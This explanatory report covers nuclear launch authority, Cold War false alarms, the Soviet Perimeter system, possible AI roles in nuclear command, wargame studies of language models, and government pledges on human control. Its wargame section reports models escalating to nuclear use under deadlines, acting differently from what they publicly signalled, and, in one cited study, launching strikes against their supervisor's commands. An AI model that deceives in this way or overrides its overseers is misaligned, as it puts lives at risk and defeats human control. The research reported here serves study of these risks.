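The crews of missiles, submarines or bombers receive the launch order as a coded message. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the message against codes from a locked safe and turn their keys together. Normally, a second centre must do the same before a missile leaves its silo.

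| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 2–8 | Officers assess the warning, and the conference assembles |
| 8–18 | The president hears the assessment and decides |
| 18–23 | Staff authenticate and send the order, and silo crews launch |
| About 30 | The first warheads arrive |

Only the 30-minute flight time and the president's decision time of less than ten minutes come from published estimates. The other times are rough because the real ones are secret. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the time, which would leave the president almost no time to decide.

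The president does not have to hurry. Bombers can take off early and wait for orders, and submarines at sea would probably survive the attack. The deadline matters mainly for the command system and the 400 Minuteman missiles, which sit in silos whose locations Russia knows.

### One president and two keys

The armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons, so no officer can be alone with a weapon or launch one alone. The rule does not apply to the president. Officers confirm that the order came from him, but nobody has to agree that it is wise, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule it. When General Mark Milley chaired the Joint Chiefs, he described himself as part of the "chain of communication" and not the chain of command.

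Officers must refuse an illegal order. But the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

Experts disagree about where the president's power comes from. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in his constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. The difference matters to anyone who wants to require a second person's approval for a first strike, because a tradition is easier to change than a constitutional power.

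The two keys prevent a rogue officer from starting a war, but they do not protect against a president who acts on a false warning. The president sees an assessment and a list of options that other people have prepared in a few minutes. Software could therefore influence the decision a great deal even if humans held every code and key.

### Perimeter

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack might kill them before they could give an order. Soviet engineers built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, better known as the "Dead Hand", and first tested it in 1984. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page by radio hobbyists, retells what Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, told the magazine Wired about how it works:

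1. A high official switches it on in a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors look for the ground shocks, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they find such signs, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and no further signs appear for 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, it gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

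Those officers could then fire rockets that flew over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The United States once had similar rockets, which Cortino and Murphy describe as a way to send launch codes when leaders could not. The American version lacked the automatic part that determines when authority passes to someone else.

In Yarynich's account, a person switches Perimeter on and a person in the bunker launches, so "semi-automatic" is a fair description. A RAND study of accidental nuclear war describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which is also accurate because the officers in the bunker are not national leaders. The degree of human control depends largely on whether those officers would feel free to refuse. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders do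 not know how it works now.

Perimeter may have been meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis, an explanation that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes from Wired. A leader who knows that the country can strike back even after his death has less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. The argument is plausible, but it comes from people on the Soviet side explaining their own system decades later.

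### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received preliminary warnings, and the emergency command plane took off. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated such an attack, so the screens showed just what officers expected a real one to look like. But the officers knew that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and they could contact the radar sites directly. Neither the radars nor the satellites had detected any missiles, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. The computers that produced the display could not take into account the state of relations or the lack of detections.

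The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* reports that the Pentagon's investigator could never reproduce the fault that sent the exercise data to the main warning centres. Engineers could not be sure they had fixed the cause, even though they could keep training tapes away from live computers.

On 3 June 1980, the command posts received another warning, and bomber crews again manned their aircraft. This time the screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts saw different totals. Officers could see that a real attack would not come and go like this, and the sensors again detected no missiles. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages with zeros for the number of missiles, and a failing chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

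During one of these alarms, an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that a Soviet attack was under way. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when he learned that the warning was false. The Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980 and gives the reported number of missiles as 2,200.

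The 1983 alarm came at a worse time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders were worried about an American first strike. On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff monitored warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable.

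Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. He had also learned in training that an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense. Operators watching the satellite images saw no rocket plumes, though conditions made plumes hard to see. Ground radars could not confirm a launch for several more minutes. Petrov reported a false alarm, and he was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile engines.

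He later said he had never been certain and put his odds of being right at about even. His superiors and the radar crews would still have had to assess the warning, so his report was not the last barrier to war. His main reason for doubting the warning would have failed against an enemy who knew what Soviet officers expected and fired five missiles first. He was right partly because he understood what the United States would probably do, which no satellite could measure.

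### What an alarm is worth

The officers who doubted these warnings were weighing the alarm against how unlikely an attack was. Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm means an attack follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

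The result is easier to see by counting the alarms over 100 million days, first in calm times and then in a crisis.

| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack on a given day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attacks in 100 million days | 100 | 100,000 |
| Attacks that set off the alarm | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that mean an attack | About 1% | About 91% |

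In calm times, an officer who dismisses the alarm will be right 99 times in 100, even though the detector is very good. In a crisis, dismissing an alarm from the same detector would be wrong 91 times in 100, because attacks are a thousand times more likely while false alarms are no more frequent.

Suppose a second sensor, a radar, is as accurate as the satellites and its errors are unrelated to theirs. If the satellites give an alarm during a crisis but the radar detects nothing, the chance of an attack drops from 91% to about 9%. If both give an alarm in calm times, the chance rises from 1% to about 99%. This is why it was such strong evidence in 1979 that the radars detected nothing, and why it would be dangerous to give up the few minutes that radars need.

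Context can also mislead. The 91% is correct only if the chance of an attack really is one in a thousand. If frightened leaders believe this when the chance is still one in a million, an alarm will make them 91% sure of an attack when the real probability is 1%. A crisis can also produce more false alarms, because forces move around, hold exercises and perhaps jam each other's sensors. If the detector gave a false alarm on one crisis day in 100, an alarm would mean an attack only 9% of the time, even if the chance of an attack really were one in a thousand, and officers used to the detector's peacetime record would trust it far too much.

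One false alarm in 10,000 days is about one every 27 years. Actual false alarms were much more frequent in 1979 and 1980. Kimball counts three more malfunctions within months of the training tape incident.

AI that reduced false alarms would help. If it made them ten times rarer in the example, officers would face one every 270 years. But an alarm during a crisis would then be real 99% of the time, and someone like Petrov would find it harder to argue against it. The remaining false alarms would reach people who had never seen the system fail, which is when automation bias is strongest.

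### Where AI could enter

AI could take on many jobs in NC3 that are far from the launch decision. The table roughly ranks them by how much damage a mistake could do.

| Role | What AI would do | Publicly reported status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Collect and organise data on ageing missiles | The Air Force is looking for a supplier |
| Network security | Help protect NC3 from hackers | Work under way |
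| Intelligence fusion | Combine radar, satellite and other data | The Pentagon is looking for suppliers |
| Warning | Separate missiles from other objects | Simpler forms in use, newer ones in development |
| Planning | Draft or revise strike options | Discussed, no nuclear use reported |
| Advice | Recommend to the president whether and how to respond | No use reported |
| Launch | Decide to use the weapons | No use reported, and officials reject it |

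The Air Force wants an AI agent to bring together data on the Minuteman III that are scattered over about 60 unconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging missiles*. The request is for maintenance and gives the agent no part in launching the missiles.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes machine-learning software, under development at the arms company Northrop Grumman in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Agahi also suggests comparing a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles and using AI to spot faulty sensors. Such tools might have helped in 1983, when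 the system mistook sunlight for missile engines. They would have done less in 1979, because the training tape imitated a real attack and the fault was in the computers, not the sensors.

In September 2026 the Pentagon went further with data fusion, asking companies for software that would combine video, radar, satellite images and secret reports into alerts about space and missile threats. The alerts should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Each would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst or straight into an automated process. The project is for missile defence, where seconds matter. It gives software no authority over nuclear weapons, but the same alerts could end up in the assessment that the president hears.

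Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though AI is making its way into cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). All of this comes from public sources, and classified programmes may be further along.

Air Force and Space Force officers have said that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons and that people must be in "or at least on" the loop, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. A person on the loop supervises the system and can intervene, which is enough to stop a Phalanx gun. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so only approval beforehand would count as control over a nuclear launch.

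### Dangers without a launch button

Lohn and Geist (2018) argue in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon. It could do so by changing what leaders believe, how long they have to decide and how safe they think their own weapons are.

AI could give the president more time to decide or less. If software assessed a warning in one minute instead of six, the president in the timetable above would have 15 minutes to decide instead of ten. But an enemy may also use AI to plan faster attacks or disrupt the warning network, and commanders could respond to faster analysis by expecting a faster decision.

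Fusing satellite and radar data creates an opening for deception. An enemy, or a third party who wanted to start a war, could feed false data into the system. When satellites and radars report separately, a forger has to fool both, and officers can notice when the readings conflict. Software that combines the readings into one confidence score could hide the conflict. A score of 80% might mean that both sensors give fairly strong evidence of an attack, or that one gives conclusive evidence and the other detects nothing. Designers can avoid this by showing the separate readings next to the score.

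A slower danger is that leaders come to depend on AI advice. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND paper based on workshops with experts, Geist and Lohn (2018) imagine AI as a trusted adviser on escalation by 2040. A president with eight minutes to decide and no experience of nuclear war might reasonably follow an adviser that had been right about everything else. But nobody can test its advice on nuclear war against real cases, since there are almost none. Agahi adds that software good at detecting launches may still lack the political context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

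The other main example in Geist and Lohn is AI that tracks and targets an enemy's weapons. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after any attack. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide this ability because they are hard to find. AI that searches sonar recordings and satellite images might find them.

The attacker has to find nearly all of a country's submarines. Suppose the country has ten at sea and the attacker finds each with the same probability, independently of the others.

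| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Even with a 90% chance of finding each submarine, an attacker would have about a two-in-three chance of missing at least one, and an American submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads. Retaliation therefore remains likely until tracking is nearly perfect. However, this calculation assumes that the chance of finding each submarine is independent, which may overstate the odds that one escapes, because a new method that finds one submarine might find all of them.

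The age of the information matters most when targeting mobile missiles. A missile truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 218 square kilometres ten minutes after a satellite photographed it, and about 7,850 square kilometres after an hour. Software that immediately recognises the truck removes part of the delay, although the attacker's weapon still needs time to arrive. Roads narrow the search, while decoys and tunnels make it harder.

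The tracking can be dangerous even if it doesn't work. Geist and Lohn stress how adversaries may perceive AI's capabilities, and they think even modest technical progress could weaken stability by 2040. A government that fears for its missiles, even if only because of exaggerated marketing, might build more of them, let local commanders launch without orders, or plan to fire at the first warning. All of these make an accidental war more likely.

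A recent version of this worry concerns "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they take off by hacking, sabotage or air strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) argues that the success of AI-assisted targeting in Iran will tempt American commanders to use similar methods against nuclear forces. Iran is weak evidence for this, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking Russia's missiles would be much riskier, because Russia could retaliate with any that survived. Russian planners still have to consider that an American president might one day take that risk.

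### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI may leave the president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised this as giving AI control of the launch button.

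Their proposal is meant to deter a sudden strike on Washington. An enemy may be tempted to try one if it believes the strike would prevent retaliation, and a response that does not need a living president removes that temptation. The president would still decide, but in advance and in calm conditions, which might produce a better decision than eight minutes of panic. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they repeated that nobody knows whether the present system would let a president decide in time.

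The main difficulty is deciding what would trigger the system. Over ten calm years, a machine that launched at every alarm from the hypothetical detector above would have a 31% chance of starting a war by mistake, while the chance of a real attack would be about 0.4%. Requiring alarms from both satellites and radars would reduce the risk of a mistake to about 1 in 27,000, but only if their errors were unrelated. This safeguard could fail if false data entered the computers that receive the sensors' reports, as happened with the training tape in 1979.

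A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, would be much safer. None of the three false alarms involved an explosion, so none would have triggered it. But it would not save the missiles in their silos, which the first explosions might destroy. It would mainly guarantee that the surviving submarines and bombers received an order to strike back, and people can give that order too. The president has legal successors, and airborne command posts can relay orders if those on the ground are destroyed.

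O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". One reason to agree is that decisions made in advance cannot cover every case. An automatic system might respond to a single stray missile or a terrorist bomb with a plan written for an all-out Russian attack. It could also keep fighting after both governments wanted to stop. Designers could add exceptions, but each would require the software to judge an enemy's intentions, which was the hardest part of Petrov's job.

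Another response to the lack of time is to stop planning for a launch before the warheads land. Some analysts want the United States to give up that option, so that a president would have to wait for better information. Others answer that he can already wait, and that keeping both prompt and delayed options makes deterrence stronger. Which side is right depends on whether enough submarines and command posts would survive an attack. If they would, the president does not need a machine to speed up the decision. If AI makes submarines easier to find, it weakens both the argument for waiting and the argument that a dead hand is unnecessary.

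## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers test language models in wargames, where players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict, because there have been almost no real nuclear wars to check an AI adviser against. In the best-known study, from February 2026, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. Another test, which included one of the same models, found almost no nuclear use. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers set up the task.

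### The first games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight countries, each run by a model, responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated and tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). The games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have escalated less.

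*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

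The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of a new AI weapon, though only for targeting. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the players' actions, which suggests that the models may be poor at simulating people.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

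On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. It publicly signals what it intends and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides move at once, and each sees the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. Signals are therefore more useful for judging an opponent's honesty than for anticipating its move.

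The actions form a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each option a number, from -95 for complete surrender to 1000 for full strategic war, but showed the models only the descriptions. To simulate accidents, the program has a 5 to 15% chance of raising any nuclear-level action by one to three rungs, and it tells only the side that acted that the change was unintended.

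| Level | What the actions are | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 125–350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, a test explosion, threats against forces | At least one side in all 21 games, both sides in 20 |
| 450–725 | Limited nuclear strikes, mainly on military targets | 20 games reached 450 or above |
| 850–950 | Threats to destroy cities | 16 games reached 850 or above |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | Three times, once by choice |

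Accounts of the study disagree about its headline figure of 95% because the paper uses it for two results. It is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, and also the share in which at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives it as the share in which at least one side engaged in signalling, but that happened in every game.

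Under the second meaning, "450 or above" includes threats against cities as well as actual strikes. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat without anyone having used a weapon. If that count is complete, at least 17 of the 21 games included an actual nuclear strike. The clear exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

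A game counts towards the 95% if either side reaches 450 on any turn, so the share of individual choices at that level is much lower. The 329 turns contained 658 choices. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or above before a game's final turn. Even if both sides had also chosen 450 or above on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11% of choices.

The paper also reports that opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals or threats. For actions at 450 or above, the text gives a rate of 18%, but the table behind it shows 4 out of 28, or 14%. One more case would make it 18%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

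When the models backed down, they chose less violent actions but never any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

### How each model played

Nine games had no deadline before the 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The wins in the table exclude games in which a model played itself, but the last two columns count each of those games twice.

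| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, which gave it a reputation for honesty. At middle levels, it escalated further than it had signaled 70% of the time. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. It was the only model to choose full strategic war, which it did on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told the enemy was about to strike.

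GPT-5.2 changed the most when given a deadline. It reached 450 in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In one game, it had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted another conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into a full strategic strike on the enemy's capital and cities. The accident rule also turned a final warning into GPT-5.2's other full strategic strike.

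Payne suspects that training on human ratings, which tends to reward mild answers, gave GPT-5.2 a restraint that enough pressure can override. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Whatever the cause, a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but no model ever did, and opponents generally treated accidents as deliberate.

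### Rules that reward escalation

The scoring may explain part of these results. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side wins when it leads by five points. Fighting wears down both armies, but civilian deaths carry no penalty. A side that attacks the enemy's capital gains territory, unless both sides do so at once. Threats against cities count in full only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the scoring numbers, but they saw territory move after each turn and could learn from it.

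The wording of the scenarios also encourages nuclear use. The first-strike scenario includes the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival scenario mentions the nuclear taboo, the norm against nuclear use that has held since 1945, but adds that "all options must be considered". Because both scenarios have deadlines, Payne acknowledges that his comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story around it. However, he reports that in earlier rounds with no enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in the first-strike scenario, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

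*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame with a different outcome, run at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Language models led two nuclear-armed countries in a long-running border dispute. The models set their own goals and could make any move they could describe. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

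League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the missing goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. But within their own games, the objective is the most likely cause. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese ships more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

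In the largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models acted as advisers and recommended a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The CSIS and Scale AI project collected about 380,000 answers, counting variations and repeats. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22%.

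A 2% rate is less reassuring over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If an adviser recommended nuclear use 2% of the time and its answers were independent, someone who consulted it 31 times during a crisis would have a 47% chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests the other extreme, with a model advising the only nuclear power in the last round of a board game. Launching wins the game immediately, and no one can retaliate. The model is told that the leaders expect to win, and its instructions don't mention civilians. All three studies tested GPT-5.2.

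| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 450 or above in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country with 12 to 20 turns to win | 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Recommend the last move of a board game | Launch in 90 of 90 runs in English |

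These rates measure different things, because a game offers many chances to escalate and a single question offers one. But the range is too wide for this difference alone to explain. GPT-5.2 usually avoids nuclear use when a question leaves the goal open and recommends it when the rules make it the winning move, so it does not have a single tendency to use nuclear weapons that a test could measure.

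### Wording, language and country

Some changes that should not matter also alter the answers. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of escalation prompts, and gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers for 24%. When added sentences said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2.

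Replacing one country with another had a larger effect. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, since Pakistan's, for example, threatens early nuclear use. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) found a difference in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that is harder to justify this way. The model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 on its own side. It struck in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy civilians were Chinese or Iranian, and in none when they were American. This was an informal test on a personal blog, and the pattern did not appear in the larger Opus 5.5.

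Language also affects how often some models launch. In Touchent's game, when neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. In a further experiment, Claude's side was already winning and the prompt was in English. Claude launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral weight of killing, which was not in the prompt. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in either language, so translating the prompt is not a general safeguard.

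### Would people do the same?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with students who had played the same four political simulations, but students are a weak stand-in for a president's advisers. The historical record is no better as a baseline, and Payne concedes that the nuclear taboo may look stronger than it is because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it.

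Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models and should not be read as evidence about human conflict. They also suggest that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The best-known writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training texts. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because League and Dawson's models presumably learned from much the same texts and found ways out of the crises until someone gave them a goal.

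A model's behaviour in wargames is relevant to real use as long as the prompts are alike. A staff officer who asked a model for advice would also give it a written description of a crisis, perhaps with a list of options and a deadline, and the model might have no reliable way to distinguish that from a game. This would be true even if, as some suspect, models produce nuclear strikes in games only because that is how stories about nuclear crises go. League and Dawson saw something like this in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation in the game.

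### Decider, adviser and opponent

Whatever causes the escalation, a model that launches in under 2% of cases or in all of them, depending on how someone describes the task, is unfit to make nuclear decisions. Models have also disobeyed orders in simulations. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and found cases in which they launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Those models are now old, but nobody has shown that newer ones reliably obey such commands. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), from Scale AI, a company that promotes AI agents for warfare, also opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

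Advice is the more realistic danger, because it could reach a president through staff who never intended to delegate anything. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. The tests measure what a model recommends but not whether its advice changes people's decisions, which is a large gap in the evidence. To fill it, an experiment could give some teams of experienced staff a model's advice and others none, then compare their decisions. Until there are results, staff could at least ask a model the same question several times in different words, and treat disagreement among the answers as a reason to ignore them.

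A model that plays the opponent in a training game can teach the wrong lesson. Planners who practised against Payne's models would never see an enemy make a concession, and might stop looking for one. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that could mirror human decisions would capture how strange people are. The problem grows if a model also referees, because its output then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

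League and Dawson still see a legitimate use for these simulations. If a real adversary takes advice from language models, planners need to know what those models tend to recommend. They would have to know which model the adversary uses and how its staff phrase their questions, since GPT-5.2 alone could give almost any answer.

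## What have states promised about AI and nuclear launch?

At least five of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have said publicly that people will make any decision to use them. Yet in December 2025 none of the nine voted for a UN resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The governments that voted no either said they supported human control or did not argue against it. Their own promises are mostly narrower than the resolution, and outsiders cannot check them.

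### What each commitment covers

| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| US defence act for 2025 | The carrying out of the president's decision | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
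| Senate committee's 2027 defence bill | Any decision to launch or detonate | Binding if enacted |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Nuclear targeting as well | Binding if enacted |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All of NC3 | Not binding |

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human "control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to what happens before a president or prime minister decides, such as assessing a warning. But the three governments did not list which actions are "critical" or explain how much human involvement is enough. Any later government could drop the pledge without a vote. So far it has outlasted changes of government in Washington and London, and the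 Trump administration joined Britain and France in repeating it in October 2025.

At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read literally, this covers neither the warning that prompts the decision nor the machinery that carries it out. Even so brief an agreement was unusual, because China had suspended arms control talks four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

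In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that executing a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Under this principle, a person must take an action, such as turning a key. It would not be enough for an officer to watch a machine and be able to stop it. However, the declaration forbids nothing specific and sets no penalty.

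The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 would turn part of this into a prohibition by barring the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, Liang reports. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left the targeting ban out of its bill.

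Suppose software searches satellite images for Russian missile trucks, assigns a warhead to each and drafts three plans for the president. The committee's clause would allow this, because the president still decides whether to launch. Gillibrand's bill would probably forbid the software from at least assigning the warheads. The argument for her version is that a president with ten minutes can choose between plans but cannot re-examine hundreds of aim points, so drafting the plans settles much of what the order will do. But planners have used computers to match warheads to targets for decades, and a loosely worded ban might take away software that helps them avoid cities. A ban's value would depend on how the law defined AI and targeting.

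The American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed is a good test of the wording. They could argue that a president who decides in advance keeps the decision human, as Biden and Xi promised. The scheme would be harder to reconcile with the committee's clause, since the machine would determine that the conditions had been met and start the launch. The principle of positive human action rules it out most clearly, but is only a statement of policy. Russia's Perimeter, which reportedly leaves the last step to officers in a bunker, could satisfy all three.

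### The vote on resolution 80/23

In July 2025, Mexico began consultations on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command. Klare describes the text as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject. Assembly records list the original co-sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Malta, and two countries where nuclear powers once tested bombs, Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

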